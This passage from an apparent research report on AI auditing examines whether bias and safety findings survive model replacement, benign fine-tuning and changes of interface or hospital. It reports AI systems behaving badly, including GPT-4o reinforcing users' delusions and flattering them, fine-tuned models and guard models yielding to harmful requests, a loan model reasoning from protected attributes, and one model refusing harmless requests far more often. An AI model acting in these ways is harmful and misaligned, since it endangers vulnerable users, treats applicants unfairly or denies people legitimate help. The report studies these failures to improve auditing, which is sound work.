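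A preference can grow on one measure and shrink on another. Mistral's gap fell by almost a fifth in euros, but its *d* more than doubled because the standard deviation of investments dropped from €106,000 to €39,000 with the new model. At OpenAI, the gap almost doubled in euros while *d* fell slightly. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could make the same replacement look like an improvement or a deterioration.

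DeepSeek's successor model favored elite founders more in whom it funded and less in how much it gave them. The older model invested in about 62% of elite founders and 56% of the others, whereas the newer one invested in about 91% and 57%. Among founders who received money, the elite advantage shrank from €30,400 to €9,400. An auditor who looked only at those amounts would have reported that the bias had fallen by more than two-thirds, and would have missed that the newer model rejected non-elite founders far more often than elite ones. The ratio of the two funding rates fell from 0.89 to 0.63. In a hiring audit comparing men and women, that change would have turned a pass under the four-fifths rule into a fail.

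For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the two tests were a year apart, so the comparison mixes the effect of replacing the model with anything else that changed in that time. The gap for OpenAI's successor model was €8,000 larger than the older model's 2025 gap of about €17,000, but €12,000 larger than the older model's gap when both were tested on the same day. A fund that relied on the 2025 audit needs to know the total change since then, but only the same-day comparison isolates the effect of replacing the model.

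Even the same-day result had changed by October, when the successor's gap had fallen to about €12,000 and the older model's was about €13,700. Replacing the older model had nearly doubled the gap in September but would have appeared to reduce it slightly in October. After Facchini corrected for all 36 comparisons across the four pairs, only DeepSeek's change in the elite preference remained statistically significant.

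All these runs used one pitch, for an AI language-learning tool, so Facchini gave six current models five more, for delivery-routing software, automated bookkeeping, energy monitoring, a physiotherapy app and a marketplace for second-hand children's clothes. The elite preference was statistically supported in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol, which showed a very slight preference in the other direction on the energy-monitoring pitch.

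Facchini had predicted a positive effect in every combination, so the prediction narrowly failed. The size of the preference also varied with the pitch, by a factor of 1.6 in Anthropic's model and 2.7 in Mistral's. However, each model received the pitches in the same fixed order, so some of that variation may come from changes during the run. In September, gpt-5.6-sol's preference had risen from 0.27 in the first half of a single run to 0.42 in the second, though this could have been chance.

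### When a bias belongs to a class of models

Facchini's theory of evidence anchoring sorts findings by where the measured property resides and who controls changes to the model. For a CV tool, the four combinations could look like this:

| | The employer controls the model | The provider controls the model |
|---|---|---|
| Bias of one model | Fine-tuning on the employer's records taught the model to mark down one college. The finding holds until the employer changes the model. | One snapshot marks down one college. An update can remove the bias, and the employer may go on citing the finding. |
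| Bias of a class of models | The employer runs its own copy of a model that, like all its rivals, prefers elite universities. The finding holds until the employer changes the model, and the replacement will probably have the same preference. | The provider's model shares the same preference. The preference survives an update, but the measured size may be wrong afterwards. |

Facchini tested only the case in which the bias belongs to a class and the provider controls the model. The other three remain theoretical.

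To use the theory, an auditor has to know whether a bias belongs to one model or to a class of models, which is hard to establish. The 16 runs cover ten different models, and all ten showed the preference. Even if those ten were a random sample, about a quarter of all such models could lack the preference, because there would still be about a 5% chance (0.74¹⁰) of drawing ten that all have it. Models from the same provider probably resemble each other, and counting the five providers instead raises the share that could lack the preference to 45%. The sample also wasn't random, and Facchini chose this bias partly because every model showed it.

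Facchini attributes the shared preference to training data in which investors reward elite degrees. For more convincing evidence, researchers could test this explanation by training two copies of a small model, one of them on text with this pattern removed, and checking whether the preference disappeared. They could also predict the direction of several biases in models that do not exist yet, including models from other providers, and publish the failures along with the successes.

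A bias can also look like a property of the class only because auditors have tested too few cases to find the exceptions. In Facchini's data, the preference for female founders was positive in all 16 runs too. The effects of a founder's origin were much less stable, but each origin group had only six names. Leaving out a single name reversed at least one origin effect in 13 of the 16 runs, although this happened only to small effects. It is therefore unclear from these data whether such small preferences belong to a class, to one model or to a few names.

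### Test scores over three generations

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) studied three generations each of four families of openly available chat models, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They gave all twelve models the same five tests of truthfulness, fairness and safety, with 200 questions per test and three versions of the prompt.

Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next. To estimate how much of that could be noise, the researchers pooled the results of each family's three generations and simulated new results as if all three had the same true score. The simulated scores differed by 2.2 points on average. A customer who assumed that the newer model would score at least as well as the older one would have been wrong in 19 of the 40 steps between generations (47.5%).

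Some model families' scores changed sharply in one generation and mostly reversed in the next. On BBQ, a test of social bias, Qwen's score went from 40.7% to 65.0% and then to 43.0%. An auditor who skipped the middle generation would have concluded that little had changed. Gemma scored 31.7%, 30.3% and 65.0%. BBQ questions offer three possible answers, so Gemma's first two scores are about what guessing would produce. Its newest model may have been better at answering the questions rather than less biased.

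The family with the top score also changed from one generation to the next in nine out of ten cases. Random reordering of the four families would change it in seven or eight. With so few families, this doesn't prove that rankings never carry over, but it gives a buyer no reason to assume that they do.

The figure of 8.0 points may not apply to large commercial models. The largest model tested had 12 billion weights, and the researchers ran every model at reduced numerical precision. They altered four of the five tests to suit chat models, and two of those used simple rules to decide which answers were correct. The model also changed size in three of the eight changes of generation, although the average without those three was still 7.7 points. The researchers used the same 200 questions per test for every model and did not keep the individual answers, so nobody can check how much the result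 depends on that selection or which questions caused the changes.

### Stereotypes in five generations of GPT

Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026), in *When LLMs Imagine People*, asked twelve models to invent "diverse user profiles," and collected 10,000 from each. They measured how closely each person's name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation were associated with social class, education, occupation and main interest, which makes 16 pairings. For each pairing they calculated Cramér's *V*:

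*V* = √(χ² / (*n* · min(*k* − 1, *r* − 1))).

Here χ² measures how far the counts depart from those expected if the two attributes were unrelated, *n* is the number of profiles, and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories. *V* ranges from 0, when a person's gender gives no information about their occupation, to 1, when the association is as strong as possible. Because the interpretation of *V* depends on the size of the table, the researchers rescaled the results so that rescaled values above 1.0 count as very high bias.

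| Rescaled *V* | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 16 pairings | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Ethnicity and occupation | 1.13 | 1.06 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.37 |
| Gender and social class | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

The average fell for two generations and then rose, ending 40% higher in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o. Extrapolating from the first three models would have given wrong predictions for both of the next two. The link between gender and social class followed a different pattern and was weaker in GPT-5 than in GPT-3.5.

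A customer's choice of model within a generation mattered almost as much. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model also released under the GPT-5 name, averaged 0.71, the same as GPT-4, while the full GPT-5 averaged a third higher.

*V* measures only the strength of an association, so it can stay high while a stereotype reverses, and a report that gave only *V* would miss the reversal. In GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models, an average of 8.2% of bisexual people in the profiles worked in IT, compared with 10.2% of heterosexual people. In the GPT-5 models, the averages were 26.0% and 16.7%.

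The rebound shows that a decline over several releases is weak evidence about the next release. It doesn't show that a CV tool built on GPT-5 would be more biased than one built on GPT-4o, because the profiles were all in English and came from essentially one prompt, and inventing people is a different task from judging real applicants.

### Repeat the whole audit, or only measure the size?

Fan and colleagues conclude that a score applies only to the exact version tested and that auditors should measure it again after every materially new release. Cao and colleagues similarly recommend treating upgrades as "fairness risk events." Facchini's results suggest a more optimistic reading, in which the direction of a bias persists and only its size needs measuring again.

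These positions partly concern different quantities, the size of a bias and its direction. Neither a fairness score of 65% nor Cramér's *V* shows which group a model favours, so most of the evidence for the pessimistic reading concerns size. Where researchers measured direction, it persisted for the elite-university preference and for the errors on darker-skinned women. Both effects were large at the start, which probably helped their direction persist.

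Suppose each model replacement shifts a gap up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 6-point gap would then have a 99.9% chance of keeping its direction through one replacement, but a 2-point gap would have only an 84% chance. Over four replacements, the total shift has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the chances fall to 93% and 69%. A large bias can therefore keep the same direction for several generations even if nothing in particular maintains it. The gap in the CV tool is small enough to reverse, as a similar gap did in Gao and colleagues' tests.

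Knowing the direction of the bias would not make the next audit much smaller. An auditor who is sure which group the model favours can use a one-sided test, which needs about a fifth fewer cases than a two-sided test with the same 5% threshold and 80% power. If the bias has reversed, the one-sided test will miss it.

The optimistic reading helps even less when a safety assessment found no failures, because there is no direction to carry over. A more capable successor may also do things its predecessor could not. This is one reason for developers to write a new safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for each new frontier model.

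An old finding is most useful for deciding what to test. The March report gives the manager a good reason to have the new model checked for a gap between names, with a two-sided test, but the manager can't reuse its figures in this year's report. DeepSeek's example suggests also measuring things the last audit didn't. For instance, if the new version of the CV tool also ranks the applicants it recommends, the auditor should check the ranking, since the tool could recommend two groups at equal rates and still rank one higher.

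## What carries over to fine-tuned models

A successor usually has newly trained weights, whereas a fine-tuned model starts from the weights the auditor tested, so more of the old audit might still apply to it. But there are far more fine-tuned models than successors. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) counted about 2,700 public models tagged as descendants of four small open models.

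Fine-tuning starts from a base model, usually a chat model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A company that fine-tunes the base model on harmless material may assume that earlier audit findings still hold, such as that the model refuses harmful requests or treats two groups of names alike.

### Why harmless training changes other behaviour

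Fine-tuning gives the model example questions with the desired answers, and adjusts the weights θ to make those answers more probable. In its usual form it minimises

*L*(θ) = −Σ log *p*_θ(answer | question).

Let *R*(θ) be the probability that the model refuses some harmful request. A small training step of size η changes the weights by −η∇*L*, so the probability of refusal changes by about

Δ*R* ≈ −η ∇*R* · ∇*L*.

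The change in *R* is zero only if the weight changes that improve the new answers happen not to affect refusals. Nothing in *L* keeps it at zero, because the training examples contain no harmful requests. The same holds if *R* is the gap between two groups of applicants. The change can be positive or negative, so fine-tuning may also strengthen refusals or narrow a gap.

Two experiments suggest that a model's safety after fine-tuning depends more on what it learns than on the fact that its weights change. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had a small Llama model answer the questions in two harmless datasets, then fine-tuned it on its own answers. It was much less harmful than copies trained on the datasets' original answers, and stayed fairly close to the base model. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*,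 fine-tuned a small multilingual model, Tiny Aya Global, on harmless instructions. An automatic safety checker then flagged 14.1 percentage points more of its Korean answers to harmful requests. Random weight changes of the same size changed the share flagged by only 0.3 points.

### Safety scores before and after

Fraser and colleagues describe early evidence from 2023, when Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on general-purpose instructions. Both models gave more harmful answers on average after that. People can also fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, so auditors cannot assume that their findings about a base model hold for every version in circulation.

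Fraser and colleagues tested how repeatable such results are. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion on two instruction datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, after removing anything related to safety. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which affects things like the order of the examples. Then they sent every version 440 unsafe requests and counted how many it fulfilled.

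All four combinations of model and dataset became substantially more harmful, but the exact score depended partly on chance. After four passes through Dolly, one Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another, made in the same way, fulfilled 82%, or about 40 more requests. An auditor who knew the base model and the full training recipe still could not have told which of the two a company had installed.

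Fine-tuning can also damage guard models, which screen messages for other AI systems. In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three of them on 2,000 examples from Alpaca. The success rate of attacks on one of them, WildGuard, rose from 9.2% to 17.1% across four sets of harmful prompts. Another, Granite Guardian, went from refusing 17 of 20 harmful prompts to refusing none.

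The Granite Guardian result needs careful interpretation because the researchers searched the outputs for refusal phrases, while a guard model normally labels messages. After fine-tuning, none of the 20 outputs was a refusal or harmful help, so the model had apparently stopped working rather than become compliant. The third guard, LlamaGuard, refused slightly more often than before. Still, a company that fine-tunes its filter can invalidate a safety finding about the whole product without changing the main model.

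The subject of the training data poorly predicts the size of the effect. *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026) trained four chat models on up to five kinds of harmless material and averaged their refusal rates over seven tests. The table shows the change in percentage points.

| Base model | General instructions | Code | Law | Medicine | Maths |
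|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −39.9 | −29.2 | −28.4 | −23.8 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −44.2 | −64.5 | −35.9 | −15.7 | −5.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | −26.4 | −22.9 | not tested | not tested | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −31.1 | −0.3 | not tested | not tested | −4.6 |

Refusals fell in 15 of the 16 cases. Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but cut Llama-3.2-3B's refusal rate from 78.1% to 13.6%. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little, but chance is very unlikely to explain the large gap between these two models. The researchers work for Lexsi Labs, whose repair software the paper presents.

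A model can refuse less often without giving more harmful answers, since it can respond to a dangerous question by explaining the danger. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) therefore used an automatic judge to measure harm instead of counting refusals. They trained four models on tasks with checkable answers and, as a practitioner would, chose the version that did best at its task. The share of Qwen3-4B's answers that the judge rated harmful fell from 27.0% to 8.5% after training on school maths. In Seth and colleagues' test, the same model had refused slightly less often after maths training.

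The number of training passes through the data may explain part of the disagreement. Seth and colleagues made one pass, while Vishnubhotla and colleagues made up to five and found that harm generally rose during the first two and then fell. But in Fraser and colleagues' experiments, harm kept rising or stayed high, so longer training does not reliably reduce it. The choice of safety questions also mattered. After its maths training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than the base model on one set and less safe on another.

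### Fine-tuned models that people have published

Laboratory experiments use fine-tuning recipes that researchers choose. Han and Takahashi instead downloaded models that other people had fine-tuned and published, and compared them with the original chat models. Their main study covered 14 models, including the originals, and used 12,538 prompts from 15 public tests.

On average, the Llama group scored 4.9 points lower on safety than the original chat model. One model in the group is not really a descendant of the chat model, because it is the version of Llama from before its developer trained it to follow instructions. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points and the median loss is 2.0. Of the remaining seven models, one lost 14.2 points and another gained 6.2.

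On average, the four Qwen descendants were 0.7 points safer than their original but wrongly refused harmless requests 20.1 points more often. One of them gained 18.5 points on safety and lost 29.7 on harmless requests. An auditor who reported only the safety gain would have missed that this model had become less useful.

Han and Takahashi picked well-documented models with varied purposes, some of them deliberately unsafe, so their averages do not estimate the risk of a typical downloaded model. But the spread within each group shows that the base model alone does not determine how safe a fine-tuned model is. Medical models vary too. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), UltraMedical was safer than its base model, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe. *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (2024) compared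 two descendants of one Llama model and found that a German-focused version produced fewer toxic answers than the original and a Chinese-focused version produced more.

### Can the old test still measure the new model?

Fine-tuning can also change how well a test works, so rerunning the base model's audit on the fine-tuned model can give misleading results. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, which are answered with a single letter. Afterwards the model had mostly lost the ability to hold a conversation, and it answered many of the safety questions with a single letter too. The automatic judge, LlamaGuard, classed many of these answers as unsafe, and the measured rate of harm rose from 27.0% to 48.7%.

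A CV tool fine-tuned to answer only "yes" or "no" could easily produce the same false alarm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend checking whether the answers are coherent before interpreting a safety score, or rewriting the safety questions in the format the model now uses.

Fine-tuning can change how often an automatic judge makes mistakes, and this can be hard to notice. Suppose 5% of a model's answers are harmful, and the judge flags 80% of the harmful answers and 3% of the harmless ones. It flags 0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.03, or 6.9% of all answers. If fine-tuning changes only the model's style, and the judge now flags 8% of the harmless answers, the total rises to 11.6%, even though the share of harmful answers is still 5%. Comparing the totals before and after would cancel the judge's error if it had stayed the same.

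Nikkumbh and colleagues looked for this problem by having people read the answers. They had trained Tiny Aya Global on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese, three times with different seeds. Their judge, Qwen3Guard, flagged 17.9% of the Korean answers to harmful requests, up from 5.2% before the training. They detected no change in English.

Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read answers from one of the three runs without knowing which model had written them. All three marked more answers unsafe after fine-tuning, with rises of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One of the researchers had also found a rise in smaller samples, but it could have been due to chance. The judge also flagged 5.5 points more of the Korean answers to harmless questions, which suggests that style partly affected its ratings. Fine-tuning therefore did make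 the model less safe, but the automatic test overstated the rise, putting it at about 1.4 to 2.4 times what the outside readers found.

The Korean rise was about as large when the researchers left all Korean text out of the training data. A company that fine-tuned in English and Chinese would have had no obvious reason to test Korean. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found similar blind spots across 357 models and nine languages. Fine-tuning Gemma-3-4B in English hardly changed its safety score in English. After fine-tuning in Portuguese, the model complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before, but its English answers showed little sign of the problem. The study's automatic judge scored English translations of the non-English answers, so the fourfold figure may be affected by the weakness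 that Nikkumbh and colleagues found.

### Does bias in the base model predict bias afterwards?

General safety tests can miss a new bias. Seth and colleagues describe a credit-risk model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate on general safety tests fell by only 4 points. But when testers pushed it to break fair-lending rules, it never refused, and 96% of its answers gave reasons based on protected attributes such as sex or religion. This is a single case from a company demonstrating its own product.

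Researchers call the idea that a base model's biases survive fine-tuning the bias transfer hypothesis. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, tested it on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. They altered the model's biases, then fine-tuned it to guess people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies. For each occupation they measured

(share of "she" biographies classified correctly) / (share of "he" biographies classified correctly).

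Altering the base model made little difference to these ratios. After the researchers reduced the base model's gender bias, the fine-tuned model was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon if the biography used "he" instead of "she." Versions with no earlier training, which had no bias to inherit, showed almost the same pattern across occupations (a correlation of 0.93). The fine-tuning data explained more, with the ratio 6.5% higher where the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher. But balancing the numbers of "he" and "she" biographies did not remove the disparity, probably because their wording still differed.

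Other early work was more encouraging. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) proposed an extra round of training to reduce bias before the main fine-tuning, and the benefit could carry over to the finished model.

Tests on newer models suggest that fine-tuned models inherit biases from their base models. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) gave models sentences containing a pronoun and two occupations and asked which person the pronoun meant. For each of 40 occupations, they compared how often the model chose that occupation for male and for female pronouns. In the Mistral and Falcon models, the resulting scores before and after instruction tuning (the fine-tuning that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant) had a correlation above 0.98.

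A correlation that high means the same occupations leaned the same way, but it doesn't measure whether the gaps changed in size. It would have been 1 even if instruction tuning had halved every gap. Sivakumar and colleagues found that the biases shrank somewhat. They make no claim about what caused the similarity.

*Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) comes closer to a causal test. The researchers found changes to the weights that reduced stereotyping in Llama and Mistral models that had not been instruction-tuned. The same changes worked on the instruction-tuned versions, so the tuning had apparently left the stereotypes largely where they were. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) found a similar pattern for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). Models with the same original training had more similar biases than models with the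 same instruction data.

Steed and colleagues' untrained models started with no stereotypes and learned the disparities from the biographies. The bias-unlearning paper therefore goes too far in concluding that models fine-tuned from an unbiased base will be "essentially unbiased."

The older result still stands because the newer ones came from a different kind of fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues used the same test before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to be generally helpful. Steed and colleagues taught RoBERTa a new task from a very large set of labelled examples, which could have introduced their own bias. If the software company fine-tunes its CV tool to write clearer summaries, the gap between names will probably keep its direction, though the gap is only 2.0 points, so a small change could reverse it. If the supermarket chain trains the tool on its own past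 hiring decisions, those decisions may matter more than anything in the March report.

None of these studies repeated a hiring audit on a current model before and after fine-tuning, so even this distinction is inferred from other tasks. The chain could answer the question for its own tool by sending the 10,000 March pairs to both versions.

### Who should test a fine-tuned model?

Four parties could repeat an audit after fine-tuning. They differ in what they can see.

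| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | The base model and its earlier test results | What others make from downloaded weights |
| Fine-tuner | The base model, the new training data and the result | How other organisations will use the result |
| Hosting site | The uploaded weights and their description | Unpublished training data, and where the model is in use |
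| Deployer | The finished system, its instructions and its real cases | How someone else fine-tuned the model |

The original developer knows the base model best and can spread the cost of good tests over many customers. If the fine-tuning runs on the developer's servers, it can also inspect each job. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes an AI auditor that receives the base model, the fine-tuned model and the training file, and rates the risk from 0 to 10. But once a developer has published the weights, it may never learn that a fine-tuned version exists. Holding it responsible for every version would include choices it could not see, and might discourage it from publishing weights at all. It would be more reasonable to ask the developer to fine-tune the model in several ordinary ways before release and report how much the safety scores changed.

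Seth and colleagues argue that the fine-tuner is typically in the best position to measure and repair the damage. The fine-tuner has both versions of the model, caused the change, and is the only party that can easily alter the training. Nikkumbh and colleagues reduced the rise in flagged Korean answers by mixing 47 of the base model's refusals into the training data, although the model then refused more harmless requests. The study of medical models calls for safety testing to be a mandatory part of development.

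Fraser and colleagues, however, think that most well-meaning developers don't know that harmless fine-tuning can weaken safeguards. Many fine-tuners are hobbyists or small firms, and a company selling its own model has a motive to choose a lenient test. The EU treats a modifier as a provider only above a certain threshold. Exempting small modifications in this way would spare the hobbyists, but it could also exempt harmful changes, since fine-tuning on only 1,035 examples was enough to make the credit model go wrong.

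A hosting site could run the same tests on every upload, which would at least make results comparable and independent of the seller. But giving Han and Takahashi's full set of prompts to all 2,700 descendants of those four base models would be expensive, because it would produce about 34 million answers to score. A shorter screen would be affordable and could catch a collapse in refusals, but it would probably have missed the credit model's treatment of protected groups. Buyers might then take the site's badge of approval as assurance about behavior that nobody had tested.

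The deployer decides whether to use the model, and knows which languages, cases and errors matter for that use. It often lacks the training recipe, as Han and Takahashi point out, and may have no one who can design an audit. But it can compare the outputs of two models without knowing how they were trained. It makes sense to require the fine-tuner to test for general damage, such as the model no longer refusing anything, and to publish the results with the model, so that the deployer doesn't have to discover the damage itself. It also makes sense to require the deployer to test the decisions it will actually make.

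The supermarket chain would both fine-tune and deploy the model. If it used the provider's fine-tuning service, the provider could scan the training file for harmful material but could not tell which rejected applicants in the file had been good enough to hire.

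## When interfaces, users or content differ

Even if the hospital runs the CV tool exactly as the supermarket chain did in March, the audit finding may not hold there, because the auditor measured what the tool did in one setting. People use a model through an interface, and they differ in what they ask it and what they do with the answers. Some systems also draw on content that changes every day.

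### The portability trap

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe a "portability trap", in which people reuse an algorithmic solution designed for one social context in another without understanding how the move could make it misleading, inaccurate or harmful. They trace the habit to how programmers are trained. Computer scientists value code that works anywhere, and in machine learning they group problems by mathematical form. Whether a defendant will reoffend, whether a borrower will default and whether an applicant will be a bad employee are all yes-or-no classification problems, so the same software appears to suit all three.

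A tool can also fail to transfer within one field. Two courts may have such different concerns about fairness that a tool acceptable in one is unsuitable in the other. According to Selbst and colleagues, statistical methods for adapting a model to a new setting provide limited help because they treat the setting only as a different mix of inputs and outcomes.

A tool's effects depend on how people use its output. In most US jurisdictions that use risk-assessment software, a judge receives a defendant's score as a recommendation before deciding on release. A developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the scores keep racial disparity below a stated limit. If judges follow the scores only some of the time, or depart from them more often for one group, that guarantee may not hold for the actual release decisions.

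The CV tool has the same problem. If recruiters at the supermarket chain interview everyone the tool recommends and nobody else, the gap in interviews equals the tool's gap of 2.0 points. Suppose recruiters at the hospital interview 90% of the people it recommends and some of those it rejects. If they interview 30% of rejected applicants regardless of name, the gap shrinks to 2.0 × (0.9 − 0.3), or 1.2 points. If they interview 35% of rejected applicants with White-sounding names and 25% of those with Black-sounding names, the gap grows to 7.2 points. An audit of the tool alone would find a gap of 2.0 points in all three cases.

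Selbst and colleagues compare software designed to be portable to generators and light bulbs that engineers in France designed for a development project. The equipment failed in West Africa, partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for the electricity. Selbst and colleagues conclude that designing code to be portable will almost always undo the fairness that made the code attractive. Evidence from hospitals suggests that the problem is common but not universal.

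### One sepsis model at several hospitals

Sepsis, in which an infection damages the body's organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such scores by their AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUC used to rate change detectors. Random guessing gets 0.5. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* describes an outside test in which Epic's model got 0.63, far below the advertised figure.

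Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared Epic's original sepsis model with its 2022 replacement, using 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new model triggered the alerts while the old one calculated scores in the background. The old model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 at one health system to 0.84 at another, so a good result at one health system was weak evidence of how well the model would perform at another.

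The replacement did better than the original at every site, but its results varied too.

| Replacement model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits that really involved sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Each health system had fine-tuned the replacement on its own past patients, so these results come from four related models. Epic introduced local tuning only with the replacement, so the original's range is better evidence of how one model performs in different settings. Exclusions also varied by site. The researchers followed Epic's advice to ignore early scores for patients without a blood count, which excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan but only 9.8% at Emory.

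Hospitals cannot safely copy each other's alert thresholds. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, the model would have detected fewer than 60% of Michigan's cases. Michigan's threshold of 14 would have detected more cases at MetroHealth but raised more false alarms.

The share of false alarms can change even if a model separates sick patients from healthy ones equally well everywhere. Suppose it flags a share *s* of patients with sepsis and a share *f* of the others, and a share *π* of all patients have sepsis. The proportion of flagged patients who really have it is

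*sπ* / (*sπ* + *f*(1 − *π*)).

In Oregon, the system flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 12% of those without it. Because 6.4% of patients had sepsis, about a quarter of those flagged had it. If the system flagged the same percentages at MetroHealth, where 1.8% of patients had sepsis, the proportion would be about 8%. A hospital audit that reports only that one alert in four is correct therefore partly measures how common sepsis is among that hospital's patients.

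A hospital's mix of patients can also affect how well Epic's sepsis model ranks risk. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes earlier research in which the model did worse at centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

Another model, Sepsis Watch, transferred well. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC between 0.906 and 0.960 at four sites in a community health system. These sites may have been more alike than the four unrelated organisations that Wong and colleagues studied. Still, the result shows that a model can perform well at new hospitals, though buyers cannot tell in advance whether theirs will.

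An Epic spokesperson told Vaidya, a health technology reporter, that local validation and customisation are consistent with the company's guidance to customers. But *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of 2,425 US hospitals that use predictive models, of which only 61% evaluated accuracy locally and 44% evaluated bias. Rural hospitals and those in deprived areas ran these checks less often than rich ones, so failures may be most likely to go unnoticed in the hospitals that differ most from the original test site.

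### ChatGPT's website and its API

Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app, but auditors usually test it through an API because that is faster and cheaper. The audit describes users' experience only if the model behaves the same way in both places.

Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested this for conversations in which a chatbot might encourage delusions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played the user without a script, as a trusting, open-minded person who could be led into delusional thinking but was not supposed to start it. The conversations began from 14 opening messages, some suggesting mania or psychosis, others about conspiracy theories, pseudoscience or AI consciousness. In one, the user had slept for two hours and believed that the building's lifts were responding to their thoughts.

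Each opening was used in four 20-turn conversations, one with GPT-4o and one with GPT-5 on both the ChatGPT website and the API, for a total of 56. On the website, research assistants copied every message back and forth by hand. Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, giving each instance a strength from 1 to 3. OpenAI offered the two API names, chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest, specifically so that developers and researchers could test the models used in ChatGPT.

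| Average strength per reply | GPT-4o, website | GPT-4o, API | GPT-5, website | GPT-5, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 7.40 | 12.70 | 2.26 | 1.95 |
| Reinforcing a delusion | 3.57 | 6.59 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| Sycophancy | 1.66 | 1.98 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| All helpful behaviours | 2.39 | 0.29 | 3.22 | 5.05 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 1.50 |

An auditor who used only the API would have overstated how badly GPT-4o behaved on the website, where it suggested outside help about 40 times as often as in the API. The auditor would also have overstated OpenAI's progress. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, harmful behaviour fell on both interfaces, but by a factor of 6.5 in the API and only 3.3 on the website.

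The evidence that behaviour differs between interfaces is much stronger for GPT-4o than for GPT-5. If the two sets of conversations are independent, the paper's standard errors imply that GPT-4o's difference in harmful behaviour was about 2.7 times its standard error. GPT-5's difference was less than half its standard error for harmful behaviour and about 1.8 times its standard error for helpful behaviour. Each set had only 14 conversations, so these results don't rule out that GPT-5 behaves similarly in both interfaces. Auditors therefore can't correct API results by applying the same adjustment to every model.

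Conversation length also mattered. GPT-4o was at first far more harmful in the API than on the website, but its scores in the two interfaces had converged after about 15 turns. On the website, its suggestions to seek help peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and became more frequent until near the end. Over 20 turns, the two models suggested help about equally often on average. A five-turn audit would have favoured GPT-4o on this measure, although a user probably needs the suggestion more after spiralling for an hour than at the start of a conversation.

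Kirgis and colleagues could not determine why the interfaces differed. The website may have had a different serving configuration, other tools or a differently fine-tuned model. OpenAI had also announced that it might route sensitive conversations from GPT-4o to GPT-5 or a reasoning model, and there was no sign that the API did this. Such routing could explain why the website's "GPT-4o" scores were closer to GPT-5's than the API's scores were.

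Testing on the website did not reproduce ordinary use either. The researchers used temporary chats, which carry no memory between conversations, and they suspect that memory makes a chatbot more likely to reinforce delusions. Their simulated user had never been checked against real conversations. The grading was also rough. The two assistants' scores for individual behaviours correlated at 0.41, though neither swapping graders nor using GPT-5 as the grader changed the main results.

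### The same test two months apart

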